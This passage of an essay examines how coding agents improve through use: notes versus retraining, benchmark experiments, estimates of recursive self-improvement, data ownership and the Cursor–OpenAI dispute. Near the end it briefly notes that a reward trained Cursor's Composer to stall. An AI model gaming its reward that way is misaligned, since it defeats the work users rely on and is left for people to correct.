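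Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* provides some evidence for this view. It measures whether systems improve over a sequence of related tasks, and the four highest-ranked of its twelve systems all kept their weights fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 using only in-context learning ranked first with a score of 0.196, slightly ahead of the same model in Claude Code at 0.185. But the benchmark doesn't compare these models with versions of themselves that train as they go, so the result is better evidence about the value of elaborate harnesses than about weights.

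Six months of work is also a lot to fit in a context window. A window of one million tokens, spread over 125 working days, allows 8,000 tokens a day, or about 28,000 characters. An agent can use that up by reading one large source file. The window would have to become far larger, or the agent would have to keep condensing its notes, as in the *Prosaic Continual Learning* calculation. Patel adds that models can get worse when their context grows beyond the lengths they trained on, a problem that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described to him in an interview. Patel also thinks that people benefit from being unable to remember everything, because having to compress what they learn helps them generalise.

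The claim that laboratories discard most of what deployment could teach them is plausible for court cases but too strong for coding, where Cursor already trains on its users' sessions. But such training works best for things that happen often and show up quickly. Patel estimates that models in training need about a million times as much data as people do, and this is a problem for retraining too. If a product fails after a year for a reason that appears in only one set of records, adding those records to the next training run will probably have little effect. Sending more experience back to the developer won't help with such lessons until models can learn from a few examples in training.

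### Is regular retraining a form of continual learning?

*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that frequent retraining wouldn't be continual learning and wouldn't let a model fully automate a job. Its example is a hypothetical in which Anthropic collects successful Claude Code sessions and trains a new model on them every month. The essay distinguishes a world model, which is a general understanding of how things work, from a world state, which is what is going on at the moment. Monthly training would improve the world model. The world state exists only in the context window, or more exactly in the stored results that the network computes from it, and is lost when those results are. People keep updating both, and can recall important events in more detail than trivial ones.

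A model retrained on a month of successful sessions might gain general skill, but it wouldn't know that a particular project moved to a different database last week, or that the team tried a certain fix in March and gave up on it. An instruction file could supply both facts, so a product that combines notes with monthly retraining would keep some general skill and some project-specific knowledge. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which experiences to write down, which to train on and which to forget. The essay describes this compression of experience as the unsolved problem, and monthly training as a stopgap.

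Retraining on successful sessions shows the model what worked, but often leaves out the dead ends that a colleague would remember. A developer could include failed attempts with an explanation of what went wrong, though at present someone would have to write the explanation.

Some researchers are trying to build the transfer into the network. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two designs from the same group. Titans adds a small memory network that changes its own weights as it reads, most strongly when the input is surprising. Hope has several blocks of weights that update at different speeds, and the faster ones hold recent material. In one experiment, models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model that learned from context lost its ability in the first language once it was given the second. With three levels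 of memory, the model scored almost as well as it had when learning one language alone.

These are small experiments. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion, though the researchers also fitted Hope's memory blocks to an existing model with about 8 billion. Cost is another obstacle. A company can serve many people cheaply because they all use the same weights, and it would lose much of that saving if each person's copy changed with use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore expects the first uses to be those where many people can share an update or a large company will pay for its own version.

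### When do the weights have to change?

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares the alternatives directly. Its authors took one small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, and gave it material in stages. Eight methods had to adapt it:

- GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE maintains a playbook of short notes. Neither changes the weights.
- SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. SDFT is similar, but also pulls the model towards its own previous version, to limit forgetting.
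- GRPO is reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. SDPO trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones.
- Cartridges and In-place TTT compress material into an added component or into small changes to some of the weights.

After each stage, the researchers tested the model on every stage, including those still to come. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on the stages before the last, measured from just after the model trained on each one to the end of the sequence. It is negative if later stages damage what the model learned earlier. Forward transfer is the average difference between the model's accuracy on each stage after the first, just before it trained on that stage, and the untrained model's accuracy on the same stage. It is positive if earlier stages help with a stage that the model hasn't trained on yet.

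In the first experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA, which changes the instructions, improved the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. SDFT, which changes the weights, was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above where they started. However, the test puts text at a disadvantage, because a single set of instructions is carried from stage to stage and an answer in the wrong format scores zero. In practice, a user could save the finance instructions as a skill in a separate file and load them whenever a finance question came up, which is harder to do with weights.

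The second experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that stayed the same. GEPA did best on the changed facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers called this "catastrophic memorizing" because the model kept outdated information while becoming less accurate on facts that hadn't changed.

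Much of that effect disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data. They removed the many recorded changes that were only formatting or rewording, rewrote the questions, and gave credit for partly correct answers. SFT and SDFT then neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the changed facts in the last period, compared with 0.17 for SDPO's untrained baseline, with little or no loss elsewhere. Reinforcement learning therefore had a modest advantage on the cleaned test, though the paper reports this for a single random seed. A coding agent could look such facts up, so it may not need to be trained on them at all.

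In the third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall in the next 30 days. Any pattern in such data is faint, so the model has to learn it from many examples. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from near 50% to about 62%. Cartridges stayed at around 55–58%, while GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years. GEPA's instructions had filled up with generic advice about financial analysis.

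This is the best evidence in the paper that some lessons are better stored in a model's weights than in written text, because a faint statistical pattern may be impossible to write down as a rule. But each year had only 50 test reports, so a single year's result has a standard error of about 7 points, and fewer future years remained for testing as training went on. A model that had only learned to predict "up" more often would also score well in a year when most shares rose.

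In the last experiment, agents carried out chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Both kinds of learning helped. With an ACE playbook built from earlier attempts, a 32-billion-parameter model completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Fine-tuning took the 8-billion-parameter model from 0% to 40.0%, but it was trained on a larger model's successful runs, not its own. The two results come from different models, so they don't show whether a playbook or fine-tuning works better. The playbook helped a model that could already complete some chains, while the smaller model needed training to complete any.

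The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings and that no single method suits them all. They also warn that the results may change with larger models or with reasoning switched on. This caveat is important here because larger models are better at reading and applying instructions.

### Which lessons each argument covers

Byrnes distinguishes information about what is going on from knowledge, which gives a learner new ways of thinking about it. Written notes work well for information if somebody keeps them up to date. Neither Byrnes nor Patel gives much reason to move a fact like the `make test` command into a model's weights.

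The case for retraining is strongest for skills that many people need, that produce plenty of examples, and that someone can check, such as looking for a project's test command. It makes little difference to most users whether the model learned such a skill during a session in May or a new version was released with it in June. The million copies of Opus 9 would be very good at collecting lessons of this kind, and Byrnes's worry about errors applies least where tests can expose them.

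Patel's argument applies to lessons that are rare, slow to appear and impossible to replay. A software team may learn over two years that customers abandon any feature that needs a separate login. The agent that wrote the code has no record of this, and the next version won't learn it unless someone reports the outcome and training can use a single case. Notes can also help if someone on the team has understood the lesson well enough to write it down.

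Byrnes is concerned with the remaining case, concepts that are new to the model and build on one another. He thinks large private codebases already cause this kind of trouble, because their parts depend on each other in ways that appear nowhere on the internet. A coding agent can often work without understanding the whole design, by changing one part and running the tests, but it would need more than that to invent a design of the same depth. If one version could make partial progress and write down something correct, its successor could start from that point, and a series of versions might eventually work through a subject that no single version could learn from a textbook.

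## How fast do gains accumulate through use, and who keeps them?

How fast successive versions improve depends on how long a lesson from one user's session takes to reach everyone else, and on how much each gain helps produce the next. These two factors are easy to confuse because a company that releases new versions more often can look as if it is learning faster. Two simple, purely illustrative calculations help separate them.

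### How long a lesson waits

Suppose a developer starts a new round of training every $T$ days and needs another $P$ days to process the records, train the model and release it. A lesson that turns up at a random moment waits half an interval on average before training starts, so the average time until everyone has it is

$$W = \frac{T}{2} + P.$$

With a five-hour cycle, like the one Cursor described for Composer, and three hours of processing, the average wait is 5.5 hours. With a two-month cycle and a month of processing, it is about 60 days, roughly 260 times as long.

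That comparison overstates the benefit of the fast cycle because it assumes that the model can learn a lesson from a single example. Suppose it needs 1,000. If users make the same correction 10,000 times a day, the examples arrive in under three hours and the fast cycle saves nearly two months. If they make it ten times a day, collecting the examples takes 100 days, and the total wait is about 100 days with the fast cycle and 160 with the slow one. Fast retraining therefore helps most with common lessons. For a rare lesson, adding a line to an instruction file is much quicker, though it reaches fewer people.

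### How gains build on each other

Now suppose that each round of gains makes possible another round $r$ times as large. If $r$ is below 1, the total comes to

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

times the first gain. With $r = 0.3$, an improvement of 10 points leads to another 3, then 0.9 and so on, for a total of about 14.3, or 1.43 times the original. If $r$ is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount and the total grows without limit at a steady rate. Above 1, each round adds more than the last.

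A shorter cycle brings these gains sooner but doesn't make them larger. With $r = 0.3$, the first three rounds produce 97% of the total gain, which takes 15 hours on a five-hour cycle and six months on a two-month cycle.

Progress can continue anyway, because companies keep adding computing power, staff and data. If those additions are steady, feedback with $r = 0.3$ eventually makes each round's gain 1.43 times what it would be without feedback. Progress can keep up its pace without these additions only if $r$ reaches 1.

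The value of $r$ depends on what the model learns. Knowing that a project uses `make test` saves time but hardly helps anyone build a better model, while knowing how to diagnose a failed training run might help. The best evidence on $r$ therefore comes from AI companies, which use their own agents heavily, including to build the next version.

### How strong is the feedback in AI research?

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a present stage in which agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and gives no date for a later stage in which agents build and train models themselves.

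These figures measure how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the research goes. An engineer can merge far more code without making more discoveries, and the first projects a company hands over to Claude may be the easiest.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the feedback itself. In their model, better algorithms make the AI more capable, the AI adds to the company's research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1, so this product corresponds to $r$.

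- Research effort to algorithms: algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level, has roughly tripled each year. Research inputs have grown at about the same rate, so this elasticity is about 1.
- Algorithms to capability: Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. They put this elasticity at about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
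- Capability to research effort: this is the extra research effort that one more ECI point provides, and there is almost no direct evidence on it.

For the product to exceed 1, one more ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would alone have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

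Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the actual figure, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers, surveyed for the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, said Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of 15%.

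The same method gives a value of $r$ for any increase in productivity. If researchers now get $u$ times as much done, then

$$r \approx 6.5 \times \frac{\ln u}{16}.$$

| Productivity with AI | $r$ | Total gain, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 2.29 |
| 12 times | just over 1 | no limit |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put $r$ at or below the 0.3 used in the earlier illustration. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates, and METR's first trial found that developers could misjudge even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

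The calculation's main weakness is that it averages over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, $r$ over those eight would be about 1.13. Usefulness does seem to have risen quickly recently. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

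Bottlenecks could also reduce $r$. Testing an idea takes computing power, and in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other training outside the final runs. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If the code that performs a model's calculations already runs at half of the hardware's maximum efficiency, improving it can at most double its efficiency. AI may also speed up tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, without producing similar gains elsewhere.

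Cunningham and colleagues include two feedback loops that depend on customers in their theory, but omit them from their estimate, partly because they expect these loops to be slower. In one, better models bring in revenue, which pays for more computing power. In the other, wider use produces more data. Ordinary users contribute mainly through these loops, so the figures in the table capture little of how much use outside the AI companies speeds up progress.

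Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a current $r$ of 0.1 to 0.2. He argues that AI can still automate only short parts of the research process and that each further advance takes more resources. He also saw no sign that progress was speeding up.

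### What has changed since September

That last point is now in dispute. In September Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. Woodhouse concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement, but a doubled pace doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself.

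METR has also reported on Anthropic's internal progress. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's finding that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration of late 2025. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Outsiders can't check this, because the report relies on private data and Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index.

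Measured progress depends on the choice of index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's version of the index. Outside estimates on Epoch's public index put the same model on the existing trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. If so, Claude may be improving fastest at the skills that matter most for AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration.

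Suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI's help, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by $2/1.2 \approx 1.67$. Feedback with $r = 0.4$ would eventually produce that multiple and then level off. Feedback with $r$ above 1 would pass the same multiple and keep rising, so a doubling is consistent with either. A clearer test would be whether the pace kept rising while computing power and staff stayed the same, but AI companies have been adding both.

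Google may be seeing a similar effect. The Random Archivist reports in *2027* that Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said on an October earnings call that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. That would let lessons from use reach new models sooner, but the evidence is a remark to investors rather than a measurement.

Many forecasters, including Patel and the AI Futures Project, shortened their timelines after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of these changes but says much of the evidence was available months earlier and worries that some people are now overreacting. Because these forecasts largely respond to the same report, their agreement adds little independent evidence.

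### Pooling what many copies learn

Patel earlier described another route to rapid progress, one that depends more on deployment than on research. In a 2025 essay he imagined copies of a model doing jobs throughout the economy, each learning as a human employee would, and then combining what they had learned, so that one model would in effect learn every job at once. He thought such a system might quickly become superintelligent even without further improvements to the underlying algorithms.

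Pooling would make each round of gains larger, since a million copies encounter far more situations than one. But it wouldn't necessarily raise $r$. What a copy learns about handling insurance claims, for example, is useful to insurers but doesn't make the next round of learning more productive. Pooled learning could therefore change a great many jobs even if $r$ stayed low. Conversely, advances in AI research could greatly speed up further AI research while having little effect on other work for some time.

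Combining the lessons is also harder than collecting them, because many, like the `make test` command, apply in only one place. Much of what employees learn in a new job, such as which manager has to approve a change, also applies only there.

Patel now puts more weight on research. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models have suddenly become very good at, where great persistence turns up results that others have missed. But checking a formal proof takes little computing power, whereas an experiment to test a new training method may take a lot. If so, the shortage of computing power that Cunningham and colleagues describe would hold back AI research more than it held back mathematics.

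### Does more use keep a company ahead?

If use improves a product, the company with the most users might pull further ahead of its rivals. More users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users. Economists call this a data network effect.

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argued in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020) that the advantages companies gain from data are often weaker than they suppose. For a strong advantage, the data has to improve the product substantially, and more data has to remain useful when the company already has a lot. A smart thermostat soon stops benefiting from more data because it can learn a household's habits in a few days. The advantage is also weaker if the data soon goes out of date, or if rivals can buy similar data or copy the improvements.

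The largest company's advantage from having more users is mostly in rare problems, which are also the hardest to train on. Suppose a problem comes up once in every 10,000 sessions. A company with 100 sessions has about a 1% chance of encountering it, while one with 100,000 is almost certain to. Growing from 100,000 sessions to a million adds little for that problem, but it raises the chance of encountering a one-in-a-million problem from about 10% to 63%.

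Data for common problems seems to be plentiful. Echo used such a small part of one day's requests that a company with a tenth of the traffic could also have had plenty to choose from. A company can't stockpile live rewards, though, so it has to keep its users. Rivals can see and copy harness improvements, such as tool search, without the data that prompted them.

Oderinwale makes the opposite case in *Automation's appetite for human traces*. Companies want records of how experts work, including the steps and judgements that never appear in the finished product, and they can't scrape these from the internet. Such records can give a company what Oderinwale calls a data moat. They can also keep customers from leaving, because a tool that has learned someone's habits is hard to replace and there is no standard way to move that knowledge to another tool. Oderinwale thinks monopoly looks inevitable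 unless people build shared infrastructure for pooling feedback.

Coding agents create less lock-in than most products, because a team that switches agents keeps its instruction files, tests and documentation. Lock-in is probably a greater danger in fields such as law and medicine, where less of a professional's working knowledge is already in files that another tool can read.

### Who controls the records?

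Whether a company can train on a session depends largely on its terms and the user's settings. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* describes the arrangements for individual users in January 2026. The retention period was five years for Claude Code users who let Anthropic use their data for model improvement and 30 days for those who refused. OpenAI's Codex also let users choose whether to allow training. Google's terms for its Gemini coding agent varied by account type, and Google anonymised free-tier records in a way that made later deletion impossible.

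None of the three seemed to let individual users view or delete particular sessions stored on the company's servers. This matters more for a coding agent than for a chatbot, because an agent reads files as it works. Someone who starts an agent in the wrong folder could send the company a medical record. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* therefore recommends opting out, even for people who like the companies and want them to succeed.

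Business customers often get stronger protection. Kiro, for example, opts them out by default. If businesses exclude their sessions and individuals do not, the training data will overrepresent personal projects and small teams. Records of how large organisations maintain complicated software over many years may be both the most valuable data and the least likely to be used to train the next version.

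*The Coding Agent Data Deal* describes users who opt in as performing unpaid "data labor". By running tests, reporting failures and asking for changes, they supply much better evidence of success than a thumbs-up button does. They may get something in return, because a subscription is often much cheaper than the same amount of use through the API, a programming interface that charges by volume. Part of that discount might be payment for data, but it could equally be an attempt to win customers.

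An individual user has almost no bargaining power, since removing one person's sessions would not noticeably change the model. A large group might have more. Coding agents generally save full transcripts on the user's machine, so members could remove sensitive material, add notes on what worked, and sell the combined records to AI companies. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* also suggests a cooperative that buys API access for its members. This would strengthen the group's position, because a company has little reason to buy records it already holds.

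Removing private information is still a serious obstacle. A transcript can contain passwords, customers' details or large parts of an employer's code, and the person who typed the requests may have no right to sell any of it. Ordinary sessions are also plentiful, which limits what a cooperative could charge. It would have more leverage if its members had rare expertise, or if the law gave all users more control over their records.

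### The dispute over Cursor

Cursor shows how companies bargain over the same gains. Its product combined a harness, records from its users and models from several developers. It built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. In April 2026 it formed a partnership that gave SpaceX the right to buy the company for $60 billion or pay $10 billion instead. SpaceX exercised the option in June and completed the purchase in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*.

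Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says its contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, and that it would not give Cursor any new models in the meantime.

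Part of OpenAI's complaint concerned distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Elon Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had done this with OpenAI's models. When a Cursor user chooses an OpenAI model, the session record contains the model's work and the user's corrections. A company that trained on such records could pass some of OpenAI's gains to a competing model. The public accounts of the dispute include no claim that Cursor did this.

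Cursor seemed able to manage without OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI served 5% of its customers. The Free Press Journal reports the figure as 5% of traffic instead. Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

When the cutoff date of 12 November arrived, OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. SpaceX then renamed the product Grok Build. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models there. The agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). It also includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs.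 Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

OpenAI has not fully explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power. Without the text of the agreement, outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX may train on sessions that used OpenAI's models.

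Each company's leverage depended on what it could withhold. OpenAI could refuse to supply its next model, but it couldn't take back what Cursor had learned from offering OpenAI's models for four years. Moonshot had even less control, because a company that has downloaded an open model keeps its copy. SpaceX gained control of the harness, the Composer weights and Cursor's relationship with its users. We can't tell from the purchase price how much of the value came from past sessions, and the users who produced those sessions took no part in the negotiations.

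### How long does a lead last?

Open models provide a rough test of whether private records of use give a company a lasting advantage. Their developers mostly have fewer users than OpenAI or Anthropic, so if these records were decisive, open models should fall further behind. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using its capabilities index, it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so the lag may not have shrunk by that much, but they give no sign that it was growing.

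The test has several weaknesses. Both estimates predate much of the recent growth in coding agents, which produce richer records than chatbots. General benchmarks may miss what a company learns from its users, such as when to ask a question or how much explanation people want. Open models may also have caught up partly by learning from closed ones. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models. If they did, the small lag shows that gains leak out, and private data may still be valuable.

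Cursor built Composer 2.5 from an open model, Kimi K2.5, and came within four points of Claude Opus 4.7 on the coding index. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* puts Composer 2.5's average cost on that index at $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code using Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Cursor did not have to train a model from scratch, but it had its own users' records to work with, which other companies that downloaded Kimi K2.5 lacked. Kimi K2.5's score in the same harness would show how much Cursor's training added, though not how much of that came from its users.

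If a follower is three months behind and both sides improve at the same rate, the leader stays three months ahead indefinitely, even though each lesson soon becomes available elsewhere. A three-month lead is 3 index points when the pace is 12 points a year, and 6 if the pace doubles. If $r$ rose above 1, the same three months would be a larger gap with every round, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small technical lead could then become a large difference in power.

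## Where should the boundary of the adapting system be drawn?

When SpaceX bought Cursor, it didn't acquire the habits of Cursor's users or the instruction files in their projects, although these also hold lessons from using the product. Ownership is only one way to decide where an adapting system ends. Four other tests concern where the lasting change is located, where variants arise and compete, who may revise the system, and what stops improving when a part is removed.

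They differ even on the `make test` lesson. Suppose the user gets tired of retyping the correction and adds it to the project's AGENTS.md. From then on, the agent runs the right command in every session.

### Where the lasting change sits

The change is in the file, and the weights are exactly what they were. Whether the file belongs to the system depends on what counts as input. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with weights $\theta$, let $x$ be a request, and let $n_t$ be the notes that the harness loads at time $t$. The user deals with

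$$g_t(x) = f_\theta(x, n_t).$$

A new line changes $n_t$, so $g_t$ changes while $f_\theta$ doesn't. Two people can agree about every step of this computation and still disagree about whether the system learned. Someone who takes the system to be $g_t$ will say that it did, while someone who takes it to be $f_\theta$ will say that it got a different input and responded as it would have all along.

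Philosophers have had much the same argument about people. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

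For Clark and Chalmers, only some of what a person consults counts as memory. They name four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case, though they are unsure whether the last is necessary. The table applies these features to coding agents.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | AGENTS.md | Skills and searchable notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In constant use | He rarely acts without it | The harness loads it in every session | The agent may never open them |
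| Easy to get at | He looks things up | Already in the context window | Depends on a search or a good label |
| Trusted automatically | Yes | Usually, but the model may not follow it | Usually, once open |
| Endorsed in the past | By Otto | By whoever wrote the line | By the author, sometimes a model |

An instruction file has a good claim to be memory by these standards, and in one respect a better claim than Otto's notebook, which he has to remember to check. Skills have a weaker claim, because agents in SkillsBench never opened some of the ones they had written. The last row also makes it unclear whose memory the file is. The user endorsed the line and the model acts on it, so the file seems to belong to both of them together.

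Clark and Chalmers also describe a twin of Otto who is physically identical to him but has 51st Street in his notebook, so he walks to the wrong street. Two copies of one model differ in the same way when they work in projects with different instruction files.

This argument supports treating the product as the system, but it doesn't extend to the whole ecosystem. Clark and Chalmers are concerned with things that drive behaviour in the present, and they contrast their view with theories in which a person's distant history helps determine what they believe. The users whose corrections went into last year's training data are part of the AI's distant history in this sense. Their theory would include the notes, the harness and perhaps the user at the keyboard, but not the retraining loop.

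Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reject even the notebook as part of its user's mind. They accuse Clark of inferring that a thing is part of the thinking because it is coupled to a thinker. The neurons that trigger a muscle are coupled to it, but they aren't part of the muscle. Deciding what belongs, they argue, requires an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition involves "nonderived" content, meaning states that, unlike words in a notebook, don't get their meaning from social convention. Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that these considerations don't undermine the extended mind, and that Adams and Aizawa's own account needs implausible extra claims to cast doubt on it.

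The first half of the objection is a good reason to be careful about what we include in an ecosystem. A power company affects every session, but nobody would call it part of the agent. Adaptation needs its own criterion, which is that the unit of adaptation must contain both the experience and the lasting change. This excludes the power company, which contains neither. The proposal about nonderived content helps less, because adaptation needn't involve cognition. It is also unclear whether a model's weights hold nonderived content, so the proposal might exclude the model as well as the file.

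### Where variants arise and compete

The storage test doesn't account for how the line got into the file. The agent tried `pytest`, the user suggested `make test`, and the choice between them depended on the test results and the user's judgement. All of this happened outside AGENTS.md. If improvement comes from trying variants and keeping the better ones, the system has to include whatever produces the variants and whatever selects among them.

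In a 1970 article on the units of selection, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out what evolution by natural selection requires, whether the things evolving are genes, organisms or groups. The members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how many descendants each one leaves, and the descendants must resemble their parents in those respects. Animal breeders use a formula that puts numbers on this:

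$$R = h^2 S.$$

Here $S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, $h^2$ is the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit, and $R$ is the gain in the next generation. Suppose the developers whose methods other people copy succeed 10 percentage points more often than average. If the copies were perfect, the next group of users would gain 10 points. If the copies leave out most of the circumstances that made a method work and keep a fifth of the advantage, the gain is 2 points. If people copy whatever is easiest to describe, $S$ could be zero, and then copying would produce no gain.

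Harnesses meet Lewontin's conditions best, at least inside the automatic optimisers. In systems such as AutoSaddler, an agent proposes edits, tests determine which are kept, and later edits build on those. Code can also be copied exactly. It is less clear that released products improve this way, because Ben Sghaier and colleagues found a lack of progress across releases of Qwen Code.

Model lineages have strong inheritance, since a company can start from an exact copy of the old weights, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, but they have much less variation to select from. A company usually tests a few candidates for release, and most of the improvement comes from training, which adjusts one set of weights in response to feedback. Reinforcement learning selects among attempts at a task, not among models.

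Users' practices vary most and spread easily, but people copy them loosely and often for reasons other than how well they work. Vibe coding spread in SWE-chat despite its drawbacks, presumably because it was convenient. So practices can meet all of Lewontin's conditions without adapting in the sense that matters here, because the conditions don't require that what spreads also works better.

### Who may revise the system

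*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) draws the boundary according to who has the right to make changes. It distinguishes occupancy, meaning who or what carries out a decision, from revision authority, meaning who may change how it is carried out. A learned component in a database can make millions of decisions a second and have no revision authority, because people installed it and retrain it.

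Tan sorts a system's decisions into levels, each of which sets the options for the one below. The scheme is meant for software such as caches and schedulers, but it fits a coding agent fairly well:

- Purpose: what the agent is for.
- Design: its main components, its objective and the rules it must never break.
- Implementation: the program code, including most of the harness.
- Policy: whatever can change without new code, such as the weights or a line in AGENTS.md.
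- Runtime: one action, such as running `pytest` once.

Tan treats adaptation as a revision at one level in response to new information, with the levels above held fixed. A single action is over as soon as the agent takes it, so only whatever produces the actions can adapt.

The weights and the AGENTS.md line are on the same level, but the AI company controls the weights and the project's maintainers control the line. If the toolmaker builds a lookup of test commands into the harness, the lesson moves up to the implementation level, and the toolmaker controls it. Tan treats the choice between these levels as a design decision and recommends putting whatever changes fastest where it is easiest to revise. By that standard, an instruction file is the right place for a project's test command.

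Tan reserves the term "AI-native" for systems in which an AI decides when the implementation needs rewriting and rewrites it. The AI must also control which component makes each decision. Every change has to pass verification, a fallback without AI has to remain available, and people must keep control of the purpose, objective and basic rules. Kiro doesn't qualify, because a language model finds the faults but people review and ship the fixes. Cursor's live training is what Tan calls self-tuning. It revises the weights on a schedule, but only people could correct the reward that trained Composer to stall, because the training loop couldn't revise its own objective.

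Tan compares this to self-driving cars. A car on the road runs a fixed policy. The company collects data from the fleet, retrains the policy, tests it in simulation and sends out an update. Tan concludes that autonomy belongs to this maintenance loop, and that asking whether the software alone is AI-native is like asking the same question about "a single parked car".

Authority to revise a part of the system is a good guide to who is responsible for it, because whoever has that authority can also undo a bad lesson stored there. But it doesn't reliably show where lessons come from, since a junior programmer might notice the `make test` problem without having permission to change the file, the harness or the weights.

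### What stops improving when a part is gone

Clark and Chalmers also offer a removal test, under which an external part belongs to the system if removing it makes the system less competent, as removing part of a brain would. Adaptation requires two versions of this test, because removing a part can affect how well the agent works today, how much it improves later, or both.

| Part removed | Work today | Further gains from use |
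|---|---|---|
| The line in AGENTS.md | The agent goes back to `pytest` | Continue |
| Users' corrections | Unchanged | Only what tests and tools reveal on their own |
| Retraining by the AI company | Unchanged | Continue in files, habits and the harness |
| The harness | Stops | Stop |
| The electricity | Stops | Stop |

The user matters most in the second column. Without the user's corrections, the agent would still run `make test`, but it would learn much less about anything else. A test of present performance alone would not detect this.

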